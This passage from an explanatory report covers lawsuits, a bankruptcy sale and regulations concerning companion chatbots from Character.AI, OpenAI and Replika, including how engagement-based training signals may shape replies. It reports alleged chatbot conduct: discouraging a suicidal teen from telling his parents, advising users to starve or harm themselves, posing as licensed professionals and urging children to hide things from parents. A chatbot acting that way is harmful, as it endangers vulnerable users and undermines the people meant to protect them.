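In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle it, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court documents did not disclose (Associated Press, 2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. In February, lawyers were still disputing their share of the money, according to Law360's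 *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The settlement is not an admission that the chatbot caused Sewell's death, and it ended the family's chance to question the company's engineers in open court about training.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling them how he felt.

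Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds details from the family's side. The organisation was a consultant to the family's lawyers. Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, and his use rose sharply over several months. ChatGPT allegedly mentioned suicide six times as often as he did and kept asking follow-up questions. Self-harm flags on his messages from OpenAI's own software increased tenfold, but the chatbot did not end the conversations.

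In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that the full chat history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safety measures.

Both sides' accounts of the chats could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and discourage a boy from confiding in his mother in another. The number of times ChatGPT mentioned suicide is weak evidence, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, and ChatGPT writes longer messages than most teenagers do. The alleged advice against telling his family is more damaging to OpenAI. If the transcripts confirm this, ChatGPT was steering him away from the people best placed to help.

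The April 2025 update cannot explain these conversations. Adam died on 11 April, and OpenAI did not release the update, which added a reward for thumbs-up ratings, until 24 April. He might have been among the few people who tested it early, but his chats went back months. Earlier versions of GPT-4o had reportedly learned from users' choices between pairs of replies, so user approval could still have played a part, though nothing in the public record of the case isolates its effect.

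The family's amended complaint of October 2025 suggests another cause. It alleges that OpenAI once told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but replaced this before launching GPT-4o with an instruction not to change the subject or leave the conversation. If so, ChatGPT stayed in the conversation because of a written rule, and might have done so even if users had never rated its replies. The family says OpenAI made the change to increase engagement. There is also a decent clinical reason for it, since a refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling more alone.

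### The other cases against OpenAI

Courts have combined similar suits into one San Francisco proceeding, which included 33 by December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In that family's suit, the father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October, one over a 15-year-old's death and the others over harm to users' mental health.

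Not all of these suits depend on user signals. In one case that joined the proceeding in February, Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing and gave it a manipulative, humanlike design. A family could win on the claim about rushed release and testing even if ratings had no effect on the chatbot.

The proceeding may still produce the best evidence yet about feedback signals. If OpenAI's engineers ever compared the April 2025 update with and without the thumbs ratings, the families' lawyers can ask for the results, although a protective order or a settlement could keep them from the public. So far, journalists have provided the most revealing internal material about engagement at OpenAI, such as the 2025 goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent.

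### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026. Many of the allegations in the complaint were blacked out until he filed an unredacted version on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several of the chats in the complaint, all from 2025. One chatbot allegedly insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and advised them to starve themselves. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In an email to the company's help centre, a user reported that a chatbot had mocked their mental illness and told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

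Kentucky alleges that the company designed its products in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". The chats that Horwitz describes don't fit well with the usual worry that user signals make chatbots soothing or flattering, since few people would give four stars to a chatbot that insulted them. A signal based on continued chatting could still favour such replies, much as it made Meta's BlenderBot more provocative. It is unknown whether anything similar happened at Character.AI, and Horwitz reports no internal document that sets an engagement target.

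The chats are better evidence of weak safeguards, since a filter for self-harm should catch advice to starve. But this evidence is incomplete because the circumstances that produced the chats are unclear. A child might have been talking to a popular character on the site, or an investigator might have been testing how far a character would go. Some users also write characters to be cruel. Unlike the other examples, the help-centre email shows that a user complained to the company in March 2025.

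Character.AI has said that it prioritises users' safety. Google, which Kentucky's complaint also discusses, said that it played no role in developing the products.

### The sale of Character.AI

Five days after the unredacted filing, Character.AI applied for bankruptcy protection in Delaware (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but US law makes an exception for governments enforcing consumer protection laws. Kentucky can therefore probably continue its case, though collecting any money would be harder.

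The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened within two days. Several of the states had begun investigating the company after Garcia's lawsuit and had found possible violations of privacy and consumer protection law. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), chatbots on the platform had posed as licensed professionals and encouraged children to use illegal drugs and to hide content from their parents.

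The company had by then voluntarily restricted what minors could do on the platform. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the states' worry that the restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. The coalition set nine conditions for any sale. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a 48-page draft contract for bidders included none of them.

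The leading bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs, a company formed the day before Character.AI named it in court papers. A judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the company. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general had by then moved to block the sale.

In the auction, the firm raised its offer from $10 million to more than $32 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Google's 2024 licensing deal with Character.AI was worth $2.7 billion. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the new owner will receive the models and existing users' chat histories, but no accounts or data belonging to users under 18. The court was due to consider the sale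 on 7 and 8 December.

Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession to the states, but the company may count children who gave a false birth date as adults. The sale also includes the models, which Garcia alleges the company trained on children's conversations. If so, deleting the accounts would not remove what the models had learned. The adults' histories are also valuable because they record which replies kept each person writing, which is all a developer needs to train a reward model to favor such replies. The announced terms do not prevent the buyer from doing this.

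### Regulators in the United States and Italy

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, including the Tech Justice Law Project, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about Replika. They alleged that its maker, Luka, had advertised the app deceptively and designed it to make users emotionally dependent. Anyone can submit such a complaint, and doing so does not establish that the claims are true.

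In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test their companion chatbots for harm. The orders are compulsory, so the FTC can obtain the kind of records missing from the lawsuits. It issued them for a study, without accusing any company of breaking the law.

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025 for processing users' data without a valid legal basis and having no effective way to keep children off the chatbot. It did not find that Replika had manipulated anyone. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka handled personal data while training the model. Privacy law may be a practical way to regulate chatbots' use of signals about users' mood and satisfaction, because most of these signals are personal data.

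### Which rules reach the signal

Most new rules for companion chatbots govern what companies must tell users or do when a user is in crisis. Few restrict what companies may train the chatbots to optimize.

| Rule | Notices and safeguards | Engagement design or training |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, signed October 2025 | Notice that the chatbot is AI; a published suicide protocol; break reminders every three hours for known minors | None |
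| New York's companion law, in force November 2025 | Notice that the chatbot is not human, repeated every three hours; a suicide protocol | None |
| EU AI Act | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Ban on manipulative techniques and on exploiting certain vulnerabilities, where significant harm is likely |
| China's draft rules on humanlike chatbots, December 2025 | Reminder after two hours; a mode for minors; human help in a crisis | Ban on designing for dependence; separate consent to train on users' chats |

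California came close to regulating how companion chatbots keep users engaged. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop these chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that clause before the bill passed. A second bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably prioritize validation over a child's safety, or engagement over the chatbot's safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that such broad restrictions might effectively ban minors from using chatbots at all.

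The notices that survived are likely to do little about flattery, which swayed people in Cheng's experiments just as much when they believed it came from an AI. Many of the teenagers who grieved for a lost companion already knew it was software. A notice could still help a child who believes a character is real, as Garcia says Sewell did. Most conversations end before a three-hour reminder would appear, but it does reach the heaviest users, who are most likely to need it. The crisis protocols address a more immediate danger and could save lives whatever signal a company trains on.

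The EU's ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour as well as those meant to do so. This matters because tuning a chatbot can have unintended effects, as when Meta's assistant started saying goodbye to people in the middle of a chat. A violation would be difficult to prove, however, because a regulator must show that the technique impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion that keeps a user for three more messages when they try to leave probably would not meet this test. The vulnerabilities the Act lists are age, disability and social or economic situation, which may not include ordinary loneliness.

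China's draft goes furthest. It would forbid companies from making dependence a design goal, but this is easy to evade, because a developer can train on session length and sincerely say the goal was a more enjoyable product. The draft's consent requirement is more concrete, since a company could not train on users' chats unless they had agreed to it separately. This would cover training like Chai's, which labelled replies by whether users kept writing. The requirement would not stop a company from using A/B tests to release whichever version brought people back most often.

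### Free speech and user choice

Companies and civil liberties groups argue that courts should not treat conversation as a defective product. The free-speech organisation FIRE, on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Judge Conway's analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The cases Conway discussed include failed suits over *Dungeons & Dragons* and over a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported an immediate appeal.

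These precedents deserve weight because publishers would stop printing upsetting stories if a grieving family could sue over any of them. But a novel is the same for every reader and does not change when one becomes attached to it. A companion chatbot answers a particular person, sometimes with a reply that a reward model selected because similar users tend to respond to it. Courts have not yet decided how much this difference matters.

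The argument from user choice is strongest for adults. Some Replika users credited the app with stopping them from attempting suicide, and some ChatGPT users were distressed to lose GPT-4o. A rule that made every companion cautious would take something from these people to protect others. The argument is weaker for children, whom the law already protects from many products that adults may choose. It is also weaker when users never had the chance to compare replies, because someone may freely choose a warm companion without choosing to have its franker replies filtered out.

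Regulating the training signal would interfere less with speech than regulating the replies. A law against training companions on session length would not make any reply illegal, and users could still ask for flattery and get it. A company could object that choosing what to train for is an editorial judgement, like choosing what to show in a social media feed, which the Supreme Court has treated as protected expression. Justice Barrett's question about algorithms that only deliver what each user will like would then be central to the case.
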